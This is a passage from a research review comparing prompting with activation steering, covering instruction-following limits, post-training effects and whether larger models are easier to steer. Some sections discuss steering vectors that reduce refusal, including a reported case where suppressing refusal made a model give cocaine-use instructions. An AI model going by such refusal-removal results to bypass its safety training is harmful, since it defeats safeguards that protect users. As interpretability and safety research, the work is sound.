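*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 46 models on IFEval and on ten close variants of each prompt. The variants reworded the prompt, changed a detail such as the word count, or added a harmless extra request. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts. When a pass required getting all ten variants right, scores fell by 61.8% for Qwen3-0.6B and 54.7% for a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but by only 18.3% for GPT-5. Small and old models therefore follow instructions less reliably than their ordinary scores suggest. The comparison can't separate size from age because OpenAI does not publish parameter counts.

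*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) allows a cleaner comparison. Vasileva gave 15 models prompts with 1 to 12 simultaneous constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs, and checked every answer with a program. The table gives averages over all the prompts.

| Model | Individual constraints met | Prompts with every constraint met |
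|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.6% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.4% | 12.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 35.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 64.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 49.4% | 17.3% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 55.6% | 31.6% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 67.0% | 49.6% |

Of the two Llama models from the same release, the one with almost six times as many parameters scored less than one point higher on whole prompts. GPT-5.5 scored 41 points higher than GPT-5.4 Pro. The newer GPT and Claude models may also be larger than their predecessors, but the Llama result makes it unlikely that size alone produced such jumps. A smaller comparison in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) also found little benefit from size on some constraints. Llama 3.3 70B did better than Llama 3.1 8B at hitting a target reading level (81% against 77%), but slightly worse at avoiding forbidden keywords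 (81% against 82%) and unsupported superlatives (69% against 73%).

How well models follow system prompts also seems to depend heavily on training. In *One Battle After Another* (2025), a test of long conversations, removing the system prompt hurt Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model, more than any other, while Llama 4 did better without one. In *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026), which tested models that also take images, reasoning before answering helped the GPT-5.4 models obey their system messages but often made Claude models worse at it. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) moved a block of 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message. Claude Haiku then followed 6.6 percentage points more of the rules, and Gemini Flash followed 8.7 points fewer. The best position for a command probably depends on how each developer trains its models.

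### How many instructions at once

The number of instructions a model can follow at once has grown quickly, though how quickly depends on the test. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68%. Larger, newer and reasoning models generally did better, with exceptions such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (52.7%) beating the newer Claude Opus 4 (44.6%).

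Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reran the test in May. Three of the original models scored about as before, but new models reached 100% at 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro started dropping words at around 750.

Other tests give far lower limits. In Vasileva's tests, GPT-5.5's chance of meeting every constraint fell below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 models fell below 50% at three or fewer. Eliav tested five models with 10 to 160 rules. Claude Sonnet 5 followed all the rules in 94% of answers at 10 rules and 24% at 40, and by 80 rules no model did so in more than 2% of answers. Eliav's two Qwen models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, scored 59% and 73% respectively at 10 rules but had nearly equal scores by 40.

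Part of the difference comes from scoring. Arize counts the share of words included, while Vasileva and Eliav count only answers with no mistakes. Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were almost independent, so the chance of meeting all of them is roughly the product of the individual chances. A model that meets each constraint 95% of the time would meet all 80 less than 2% of the time. This scoring also magnifies small improvements. If a newer model raises the success rate per constraint from 90% to 98%, its chance of meeting all eight constraints in a prompt rises from 43% to 85%.

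Models also follow some kinds of rules better than others. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that GPT-4o, given a single instruction, included required keywords 98% of the time but hit a required sentence count only 73% of the time. A model can include a keyword anywhere in the text, but it has to keep track of a sentence count until the end. With each added constraint in Vasileva's test, the success rate for structural constraints like sentence counts fell by twice as large a share of its initial value as the rate for wording constraints did.

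Kutomanov tried to remove such differences by using a single kind of rule, which replaces one word with another in meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could follow 37 or 38 of these rules at once, applying each correctly 95% of the time. This count allows a clean comparison between models, but so far it has been measured for only one.

AxBench asks for one concept at a time, so its scores leave out this growing ability to combine instructions.

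### What a prompt does to the activations

A prompt also changes a model's activations, which makes it possible to compare it with steering directly. Heyman and Vandeputte did this by taking an answer that a model had written under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and running the model on that answer twice, with and without the instruction. At each token of the answer, the prompt's effect is

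Δ = activation with the prompt − activation without it.

For sycophantic answers from Llama-3.2-3B, Δ was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. Ordinary steering adds the same αv at every token, so it strongly affects many tokens that a prompt would hardly change.

Their Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) method keeps the idea of a single direction v, which is why they call it rank-1, but lets the amount vary. A small formula reads the amount from the activation h at each token:

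λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

h ← h + α λ(h) v

Here w is a learned vector that picks out the tokens where a prompt would act, and b is a learned number that sets the threshold. If b is −2 and w·h is 3 at one token, λ is 1 and the token receives αv. If w·h is 0.5 at the next token, λ is 0 and that token does not change.

To train PSR, the researchers had each model answer questions under prompts for a trait and kept only coherent answers that showed the trait. They then adjusted v, w and b to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones at the steered layer and every later layer. PSR sometimes outperforms the prompt it imitates because it is trained only on answers where the prompt worked. A second version has its own v, w and b at every layer and imitates the whole process by which a prompt acts.

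The table shows how strongly answers expressed three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), scored out of 100, with each steering method set to the same coherence as prompting.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
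| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength by token helps a lot when steering acts at one layer. With steering at every layer, PSR beats prompting on all three models, but constant vectors do nearly as well. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far steered activations were from prompted ones at each layer. Constant vectors applied at one layer initially left the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did, but in later layers they were closer than unsteered activations. The later layers seem to redistribute the constant push toward the tokens that need it, which may explain why constant vectors do nearly as well as PSR when steering at every layer. All-layer PSR came closer to the prompted activations than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did.

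All-layer PSR also outperforms prompting on AxBench, though by less at 9B than at 2B. On IFEval's formatting instructions, it falls behind prompting as the model grows. Gemma-2-2B followed 68.7% of instructions with the best PSR version and 66.8% with prompting. On Gemma-2-9B, the rate with prompting was 19 points higher, at 85.7%, while the rate with PSR, which imitates prompting, was only three points higher, at 71.9%.

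Heyman and Vandeputte attribute steering's shortfall to its use of a single direction. For several kinds of instruction, training barely brought the activations closer to the prompted ones, so one direction could not have captured the prompt's effect. Some instructions also contain a detail that changes from prompt to prompt, such as the number of sections, which one vector per instruction type cannot represent. Without those types, the best all-layer version beat prompting on three of four models. A trait is probably close to a single direction at any model size, while a larger model can make better use of the details in an instruction. Combining one-layer PSR with the prompt still raised accuracy on Gemma-2-9B to 93.1%.

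### How much can one token carry?

If a prompt acts strongly on only some tokens, steering might need to touch very few. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested this in October 2026, starting from how attention works. At each position, an attention head takes a weighted average over the tokens it can draw on:

output = Σ aⱼuⱼ / Σ aⱼ

where aⱼ is the weight on token j and uⱼ is the information that token contributes. Adding a prompt token adds one more term to both sums. Steering the last input token can reproduce the result if it gives that token the combined weight of both tokens and the weighted average of their information. If the original token has weight 1 and the prompt token weight 3, the steered token needs weight 4 and must carry one quarter of its old information and three quarters of the prompt's. Zhu and Zhu proved that a single added vector can do this whenever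 some direction changes a token's weight without changing its information.

The proof covers one attention layer and holds the other tokens' activations fixed, so it does not show that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model. The match is also exact only at a limited set of positions in the answer. Each extra prompt token tends to shrink this set, and in OLMo 3 7B the errors generally grew as prompts got longer. This fits the IFEval result, since a long, detailed instruction is harder to compress into one vector than a short request for a trait.

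Zhu and Zhu then tried steering only the final prompt token, or five tokens starting from it. They tested this "prefix steering" on Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models of 7 and 32 billion. It often kept much of the control that steering every token gives, and did less damage to accuracy on MMLU-Pro and mathematics problems. It even controlled the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. The steered tokens influence the first words of the answer, and those words become context for everything that follows, much as a prompt does.

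Whether steering or prompting worked better depended on the task. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxing mathematical answers. Steering gave stronger control over refusing harmful requests and writing mathematical answers in plain text without a box. Models tend to box their answers anyway, and Zhu and Zhu suggest that prompting may be weaker when a request goes against a model's preferred behaviour.

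### Where post-training weakens prompting

Post-training creates many of those preferences, so it can make some prompts less effective even as it teaches the model to obey commands. Prompts become better at controlling the model through explicit requests, such as for a format, a task or a checkable rule, but worse at getting it to predict one particular person's answers, reproduce the spread of opinion in a group, or argue from values that training disfavoured.

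Sorensen and colleagues tested how instruction tuning affects learning from examples. They gave models a description and several examples from one source, such as one person's survey answers, and asked for the next one. They compared base and chat versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the best of three prompt formats for each chat model. Across 76 comparisons, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. On eight ordinary ability tests in the same format, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. Chat models can therefore still use examples to recognize which task to do, but they are worse at using them to learn something new about a source.

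The size of the loss depends on the measure. When predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, an international poll on beliefs, the Gemma base model got 42.1% right and the chat model 40.4%. But the probability typically given to the person's real answer fell from about 22% in the base model to under 2% in the chat model, because the chat model is much too confident when it is wrong. The chat model is therefore nearly as good at giving one plausible answer, but much worse at simulating the range of opinion in a population.

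The base and chat versions differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show which part of post-training causes the damage. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) isolated one possible cause by training models to prefer one end of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. The training used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each end. They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, direct preference optimisation on GPT-4.1 mini, and reinforcement learning on Llama 3.1. At the start, the models could answer from either side when instructed. As training went on, they first came to favour the trained side by default, then increasingly failed to follow instructions to take the other, even on topics absent from training.

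The mathematics of reward training helps explain why the default shifts so far. Such training typically maximises reward while penalising distance from the original model, and its ideal result multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

exp(β × reward gap)

where β grows as the penalty weakens. With a reward gap of only 0.1 and a β of 50, the odds shift by a factor of about 148. A slight majority among the people rating answers can therefore become a near-certainty in the model. Dierking and colleagues found that a larger β also made models harder to prompt toward the other side.

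The models failed mostly because they increasingly could not tell which of two answers matched the opposing view. Refusal to follow a view they could recognise accounted for only a small share of cases. The researchers then trained the final Llama models only to match answers to views. Recognition and the ability to follow either side both rose from near zero to over 90%, while the default largely stayed in place. The recognition questions were worded much like the steering instructions, which may have inflated the recovery. The models' training was also far more one-sided than any commercial chat model receives, so the experiment shows how the loss can arise but gives little evidence of how much of it users of ordinary chat models face.

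Both studies suggest that developers could avoid much of this loss of flexibility. Sorensen and colleagues trained base models on varied human answers from many sources, and the trained models usually adapted to examples as well as the base models did, and sometimes better. Neither study compared different sizes within one model family, so it is unclear whether larger chat models lose more flexibility or less.

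## Do larger models become harder or easier to steer?

Researchers have reported both results, but the evidence so far supports neither as a general rule. Studies differ in the behaviour steered, the scoring method, the steering strength and the number of layers that receive the vector, and any of these can change which model seems easier to steer. Larger models look harder to steer when researchers steer one layer at one fixed strength, but a study that tried many strengths found that an 8B and a 70B model could be pushed equally far. Larger models look easier to steer when researchers steer nearly every layer at once, but better vectors can reverse this ranking.

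### Refusal in three sizes of Llama 2

The main evidence that larger models are harder to steer comes from *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2024). They used contrastive activation addition (CAA) to try to change how often Meta's Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters refuse harmful requests.

Each item in their dataset pairs a harmful request with two answers. One item asks for help stealing money, with a refusal as answer A and a list of tips as answer B. The researchers used these pairs to build one refusal vector per layer from the activations at the last token. On test items, they added the vector at a single layer, at every token position, and measured how much more often the model chose to refuse than it did without steering. They repeated this for every layer, and also with the vector subtracted.

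The largest effect that they could get from any layer shrank as the model grew. They summarised the trend with a curve:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

Here x is the parameter count in billions and y is the peak effect, which appears to be a change in the probability of the refusing answer. The table lists the curve's values next to each model's depth.

| Llama 2 model | Peak effect on the curve | Layers | Layers after a vector added at 0.4 relative depth |
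|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.21 | 32 | 19 |
| 13B | 0.09 | 40 | 24 |
| 70B | 0.08 | 80 | 48 |

The researchers fitted an exponential curve with three free parameters to three models. Such a curve can pass through practically any three falling values, so the good fit is no evidence that steering declines exponentially. The formula also extrapolates poorly. For a 1B model, it predicts an effect of 1.66, but a probability cannot change by more than 1. Above 13B it is almost flat, so it predicts about the same effect for a 400B model as for the 70B one.

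More than 90% of the drop in the steering effect occurs between the 7B and 13B models, which differ less than twofold in size. The effect hardly changes between 13B and 70B, a fivefold difference. The trend therefore depends heavily on the 7B model, which might be unusually easy to steer for reasons unrelated to its size.

Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models may "drown out" the vector because more computation follows it. The layer counts don't fit this explanation well. Steering worked best about 40% of the way through the layers, which leaves 19 later layers in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B and 48 in the 70B. If later layers weakened the vector's effect, the 24 extra layers in the step from 13B to 70B should weaken it much more than the five extra layers in the step from 7B to 13B, but the measured effects show the opposite.

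Steering strength is a more likely cause. The researchers added the vector at its natural length (the average length of the differences it came from) and did not scale it up for the larger models. They suggest scaling it up, and adding it at several layers, for future experiments. If relative strength varies as much between Llama 2 models as Wu, Zhao and Chen found between Qwen3 models, two Llama 2 models could differ more than twofold, about the size of the fall from 7B to 13B.

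### Adding refusal and taking it away

At all three sizes, subtracting the refusal vector had a larger effect than adding it. Ali and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of post-training in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. They suppose that RLHF had already pushed the chat models close to maximum refusal, so there was much more room to reduce refusal than to increase it. They add that this explanation needs testing on more behaviours.

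A model's rate of the target behavior before steering may also affect the comparison between sizes, because the same push produces a smaller percentage-point change as that rate nears 100%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small model refuses 70% of harmful requests and a large one 92%, and that steering doubles the odds of refusal in both. The small model rises to 82%, a gain of 12 points, and the large one to 96%, a gain of 4. The larger model looks three times harder to steer, even though the odds changed by the same factor in both. Comparing changes in odds would avoid much of this problem, as would reporting each model's unsteered rate next to the change.

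The best layers for adding and subtracting refusal were also closer together in larger models. They were two layers apart at 7B, one apart at 13B and identical at 70B. Ali and colleagues think this might mean larger models keep their features more distinct, which would allow more precise steering. But a gap of one or two layers is small enough to be noise, and it is hard to conclude much from one behaviour.

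### Trying more than one strength

*Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* (Hao, Panda and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the Llama 2 paper, varied the steering strength and got a different answer. The researchers steered the chat versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their CAA vectors came from Anthropic's model-written evaluations, which are questions with two opposed answers, and covered personality traits, political bias and safety-related behaviours such as seeking power. They measured the effect as the change in how often the model picked the answer that matches the behaviour.

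In a sweep across layers at a strength of 1, the best layer was 15 of 32 in the 8B model and 29 of 80 in the 70B, or relative depths of 0.47 and 0.36, close to the 0.4 found in Llama 2. In a second sweep, over strengths from −10 to +10, steering worked as intended up to about +2 in the 8B model and about +6 in the 70B, after which the models began to break down. Averaged over the behaviours, both models reached the same peak, and the 70B curve had a similar shape to the 8B curve but covered a wider range of strengths.

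A stretched curve would explain much of the Llama 2 result. If the 70B model needs three times the strength to show the same effect as the 8B model, it would look about a third as steerable at low strengths, where the effect is roughly proportional to the strength. In the Llama 2 result, the 70B model's effect is 39% of the 7B model's, which is not far off. However, stretching doesn't explain why the 13B model had already lost nearly as much as the 70B, and the two studies used different generations of Llama and different behaviours.

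The larger model also did better with cruder vectors. Hao and colleagues made a second kind of vector from a single pair of opposed descriptions, such as one telling the model to maximise its control over decisions and one telling it to defer to humans. Adding this vector moved the 70B model's answers in the intended direction, but had not clearly done so for the 8B model. Hao and colleagues suspect that larger models represent such concepts better, so that even a short description gives roughly the right direction. The effect was much weaker than that of the CAA vectors, and two models are too few to show a trend, but this is one of the few hints that a concept's direction may be easier to find in a larger model.

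### Do larger models lose less quality?

Hao and colleagues also concluded that steering damages larger models less. They had DeepSeek R1 generate 540 new questions meant to resemble real user requests, half asking for a choice between two options and half open-ended. Llama 3 70B then scored each steered answer for behaviour and coherence. As steering strength increased, coherence fell much faster in the 8B model than in the 70B model. One weakness is that Llama 3 70B judged answers from a steered copy of itself, and a judge may favour text like its own.

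Sprejer and colleagues got similar results with Auto Steer, with coherence falling less than half as much at 70B as at 8B. Because the pattern appears with two methods, it seems fairly safe to say that a 70B Llama stays fluent under steering for longer than an 8B one.

Hao and colleagues also tested both models' accuracy while steering them at a strength of +2, using MMLU questions from the dev split, which has only five questions per subject. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the unsteered model, with vectors computed from different numbers of examples.

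| Examples behind the vector | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30.7% | −60.0% |
| 5 | +3.2% | −9.0% |
| 21 | +2.1% | −13.8% |
| 55 | +3.2% | −7.4% |
| 89 | +3.7% | −8.4% |

The 70B model lost more MMLU accuracy at every sample size, while the 8B model did slightly better with steering than without it when the vector came from five or more examples. This contradicts the paper's headline claim about degradation. It is also surprising because a strength of +2 is near the end of the 8B model's usable range but well inside the 70B's. The small test probably explains part of the result, since 3% of an MMLU score is only a handful of questions, and a stronger model also has more accuracy to lose. Sprejer and colleagues, who used a different method and a different set of MMLU questions, found that accuracy fell more at 8B than at 70B. The larger model's advantage is therefore well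 supported for fluency but unsettled for knowledge.

The steering vectors came from multiple-choice questions and worked on other multiple-choice questions, but they made no obvious difference to either size of Llama 3 model on the 540 new questions, which were realistic requests. A model that is easy to steer on one format may therefore be nearly unsteerable on another, and comparing model sizes on multiple-choice questions gives little evidence about behaviour in a conversation. Hao and colleagues also concede that their main score has a ceiling, because a model that is honest 95% of the time can improve by at most five percentage points.

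### Steering nearly every layer at once

The claim that larger models are easier to steer comes from a group led by Mikhail Belkin and Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan. Their method adds a vector at nearly every layer instead of just one. *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and the group published a larger study in *Science* in February 2026.

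To build the vectors, they take a few hundred prompts and give half of them a prefix that brings out a concept, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. They run the model on all of them, record the activation near the end of each prompt at every layer, and label the activation 1 if the prompt had the prefix and 0 if it did not. At each layer, they then train a small predictor to tell the two groups apart. It is a Recursive Feature Machine, which predicts the label of a new activation z from the labelled activations xᵢ, with closer ones counting for more:

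f(z) = Σ aᵢ exp(−√((z − xᵢ)ᵀ M (z − xᵢ)) / L)

The numbers aᵢ come from fitting the labels, L sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance, and the matrix M determines which directions count toward distance. At first M treats all directions equally. After each fit, the researchers compute the gradient of f at every training activation, which shows the direction in which a small change would alter the prediction most. They set M to the average of the gradients' outer products:

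M ← average of ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Then they fit again with the new M. After several rounds, distances depend mostly on the directions that separate the prefixed prompts from the rest. The concept vector is the strongest of those directions, the top eigenvector of M, scaled to length 1.

To steer, they add the layer's own concept vector c to the activation at each layer and each token, with one multiplier ε for the whole model:

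h ← h + εc

The vector is therefore added again at every layer, so it never passes through a long run of layers that could weaken it. If the drowning-out explanation were right, this kind of steering would avoid the problem.

The *Science* study covered 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, places someone loves, expert professions and personas such as Aristotle. According to *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, an article from Belkin's university, UC San Diego, the researchers tested some of the largest open models, including Llama and DeepSeek models, but could not test closed ones such as Claude. They "observed that newer and larger LLMs were more steerable."

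The quoted sentence combines release date with size, and a comparison cannot separate their effects if the larger models also tend to be newer.

The group also presents steering as a way to overcome the limits of prompting. UC San Diego reports that steering improved models' translation of Python code into C++, and that turning down the concept of refusal led a model to give instructions for using cocaine. The researchers take such results as a sign that models contain knowledge that their responses don't show. Refusal is hard to remove with a plain prompt because post-training reinforces it.

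For the 512 concepts, prompting is probably a strong competitor to steering, because the vectors come from prompts whose prefixes already bring out the concept. A user who wanted the model to act afraid of marriage could write the prefix instead. Beaglehole and colleagues' earlier paper has a clearer win over prompting, but in detection rather than steering. Predictors trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B recognised hallucinated answers in one benchmark 93.8% of the time, while GPT-4o, prompted to judge the same answers, was right 65.2% of the time. This shows that activations hold usable information, but reading a concept is easier than controlling it.

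### The same benchmark can favour either size

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) reports success rates by model on the same 512 concepts. This follow-up reuses the benchmark and scoring from the *Science* study, which Radhakrishnan co-led.

The steered model answers five questions for each concept, such as "What is the scariest thing in the world?", usually in 20 words or fewer. GPT-4o marks each answer 1 if it fits the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers try several strengths, keep the best mark for each question and average the five marks. A score of 80% means that, on average, four of the five questions had at least one strength that worked. The paper describes this as the share of concepts steered, which is similar but not identical.

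Davarmanesh and colleagues changed how the vectors are made in two ways. They took the activations from a better-chosen token at the end of the prompt, which alone raised the 8B model's score by almost 30 points. They also replaced the labels of 0 and 1 with graded ones. Each graded label is the amount of attention that the chosen token gives to the prefix, so prompts that the prefix hardly influences count for less. For example, a prefix about fearing snakes strongly affects a model's answer about its greatest fear but hardly affects its answer about the colour of the sky, yet the old labels treat both prompts as equally fearful.

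| Model | How the vectors were made | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0/1 labels, original token | 49.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0/1 labels, better token | 78.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Graded labels, better token | 94.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0/1 labels | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Graded labels | 72.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Graded labels, three times the data | 84.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0/1 labels | 74.7% |
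| Llama-3.3-70B | Graded labels | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Graded labels, three times the data | 85.9% |

With the original vectors, the 8B model scores 49.3%, far below both 70B models, so larger models look much easier to steer. With the better token, it scores 78.2%, between the two 70B models. With graded labels, it scores 94.8%, about nine points above the best 70B score. All three comparisons use the same concepts, questions and judge.

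The comparisons are not perfectly matched. Davarmanesh and colleagues do not state which token they used for the 70B models with 0/1 labels, so the 34-point gap between 49.3% and 83.0% may come partly from the token. They also ran most of their side experiments on the 8B model, including those comparing tokens and five ways to compute the vector, so the token and method they chose may suit that model best. The 94.8% result is better evidence that an 8B model can be highly steerable than that a 70B model is less steerable. Still, the 45-point gain from an improvement at one model size is larger than any effect of size in the table.

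Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size, so comparing them shows the effect of the newer release. Llama 3.3 scores about 10 points higher than Llama 3.1 with graded labels but about 8 points lower with 0/1 labels, so being newer helps no more consistently than being larger.

The size comparison also changes with the kind of concept. With 0/1 labels, the better token for the 8B model and Llama-3.1-70B as the larger model, the scores by class were:

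| Concept class | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Fears | 72.7% | 56.6% |
| Loved places | 77.9% | 88.8% |
| Personas | 62.7% | 90.1% |
| Experts | 78.6% | 87.5% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 91.8% |

The larger model was 27 points better at personas and 16 points worse at fears, so which model scored higher overall would have depended on the benchmark's mix of personas and fears.

### What the scoring hides

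Keeping the best of several strengths for each question inflates every model's success rate, and can inflate some more than others. If each strength had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one would succeed 88% of the time with six strengths and 97% with ten. In practice the inflation is smaller, because answers at neighbouring strengths resemble each other. Davarmanesh and colleagues checked this on the 8B model by giving the 0/1-label vectors the longer list of strengths used for the graded-label vectors. No class changed by more than about five points, so extra attempts explain little of the gain from graded labels.

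The scoring also doesn't rate coherence separately, and incoherence is harder to detect in 20-word answers. One steered Qwen answer about a favourite place was a jumble of coffee, cozy corners and coasts. A test with longer texts, or with a fluency score like AxBench's, could lower all the models' scores and change their ranking.

When researchers steer nearly every layer, the usable range of strengths appears to be narrower in larger models. Davarmanesh and colleagues generally set the lowest strength where answers start to differ from the unsteered ones and the highest where they become incomplete or incoherent. For vectors from 0/1 labels, they reused the ranges from the earlier study. The table gives each model's range and how far the highest strength exceeds the lowest.

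| Model | Layers steered | 0/1 labels | Graded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 0.55 to 0.80 (45%) | 0.55 to 1.00 (82%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 79 | 0.40 to 0.45 (13%) | 0.40 to 0.58 (45%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79 | 0.40 to 0.45 (13%) | 0.44 to 0.58 (32%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47 | 6 to 9.5 (58%) | 6 to 9.5 (58%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63 | 15 to 21 (40%) | 15 to 21 (40%) |

In both families, the larger model has the narrower range. This makes sense if the same multiplier applies at every layer, because a small increase in ε adds up to more over 79 layers than over 31. These ranges are only a rough guide because the researchers chose them by hand, but the trend is the opposite of the one in the single-layer sweeps, where the 70B model tolerated three times the strength of the 8B. A larger model may tolerate stronger steering than a smaller one at a single layer, but less when researchers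 steer every layer.

### Which differences could reverse the result

| Study | Behaviour | Score | Strengths | Layers steered | Larger models were |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Refusal | Change in choice between two answers | One | One | Harder to steer |
| Hao and colleagues | Personality, politics, safety | Same, plus coherence | −10 to +10 | One | Equal at the peak |
| Beaglehole and colleagues, *Science* version | 512 concepts | Judge, best of several strengths | Several | Nearly all | Easier to steer |
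| Davarmanesh and colleagues | The same 512 concepts | The same | 6 to 10 | Nearly all | Easier or harder, depending on the vectors |

Of the differences between these studies, strength scaling is the most likely cause of the disagreement. A strength value means little outside the setting it was chosen for. The vectors in the Llama and Qwen runs above all have length 1, yet Qwen2.5-32B needed multipliers about 40 times those of the 70B Llamas. The required strength also depends on the method. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), which steered three chat models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters toward 150 concepts, vectors from a trained classifier needed about 20 times the strength of difference-in-means vectors for a similar effect on two of the models. A fixed strength can therefore make larger models look harder to steer, as it did in Llama 2, or easier, as it did in Wu, Zhao and Chen's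 uncorrected Qwen3 test.

Changing the number of layers steered could also reverse the result. If a vector at one layer becomes a smaller part of the residual stream in a deeper model, single-layer steering at a fixed strength will fall behind as models grow, while steering at every layer will not. The stretched Llama 3 curve suggests that a higher strength at one layer can compensate, at least up to 70B. But the usable ranges were narrower in the all-layer runs, so a tester who tried the same few strengths on every model size could miss the larger model's range entirely.

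The choice of behaviour matters because post-training affects some behaviours far more than others. Refusal is among the behaviours that developers train hardest, so a large chat model starts near the ceiling, whereas developers don't train models against having a favourite city. Some concepts are also harder to capture with a vector, whatever the model's size. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* found that surface features such as emoji use and punctuation were much harder to steer than broader concepts. Hao and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, also treat steerability as mostly a property of the dataset and the target. In their own sweep, effects had a standard deviation of about 10 points across behaviours at both model sizes. A study of one behaviour, such as the Llama 2 study, could therefore find a trend in either direction by chance.

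Tests that ask for a choice between two letters can also give different rankings from tests that ask for an open-ended answer. Choosing a letter depends on the probability of a single token, so a little steering can decide it, particularly if the two letters were almost equally likely. An open-ended answer has to stay on target over many tokens, during which the model may drift back to what it would have written without steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes, 2026) reports such self-correction in Llama-3.3-70B, which a multiple-choice test would probably miss.

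A 2025 survey compared four papers and found no clear relation between model size and steerability. This is about what one would expect given how much their methods differed, and it doesn't show that size has no effect. An effect that is consistent within each method could still disappear in a comparison of studies that use different steering strengths, layers and scores.

Steerability shows little clear difference with size in the best comparisons within a single model family, which use the same method across sizes and tune the steering strength. RePS vectors scored only slightly higher on Gemma-3-27B than on Gemma-3-12B, and the peak effects in Llama 3 were equal at 8B and 70B. A fairer test would compare at least four sizes from one release, search over layers and relative strengths separately for each, score several behaviours in open-ended text, and report how often each model shows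 those behaviours without steering. It would also need to include models above 70 billion parameters, since no comparison that reports numbers for each size goes beyond that.

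## How much does steering a deep model depend on the layer and token chosen?

Both choices matter a great deal. On Llama-3.1-8B, Davarmanesh and colleagues raised the average score over 512 concepts from 49.3% to 78.2% by changing only the tokens from which they took the steering vectors. The layer can matter even more, because a vector that changes a model's answers at one layer may do nothing at another. In most sweeps of chat models, the best layer is between a third and two thirds of the way through the model, but it varies with the model and the behaviour. Few researchers have run the same sweeps on small and large models, so there is little evidence on whether deeper models are more sensitive to these choices.

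### Why the layer matters

A steering vector should enter the model after the early layers have formed the concept, while enough layers remain to act on it. In the first layers, the residual stream mostly describes individual tokens, so it may not have a direction for "cautious" or "flattering" that later layers would use. In the last layers the direction exists, but little computation remains for it to change what the model writes.

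In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers steered two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, at layers a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the way through, using vectors that captured what narrow fine-tuning had changed. Steering worked best at the halfway layer and got worse with depth after that.

The early-layer problem is easier to miss because a classifier can detect a concept at layers too early for steering to work. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained classifiers on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B to recognise the answers to simple prompts, such as sums and sequences of weekdays. The classifiers were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. The residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large a classifier can find a direction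 that separates almost any two groups, whether or not later layers use that direction.

Detection scores don't identify the best layer to steer among later layers either. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested a LLaMA, a Qwen and a Gemma model, and found that the detection score (where 1 is perfect) varied by at most 0.04 from three eighths of the way through the layers to the end.

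### How a layer sweep works

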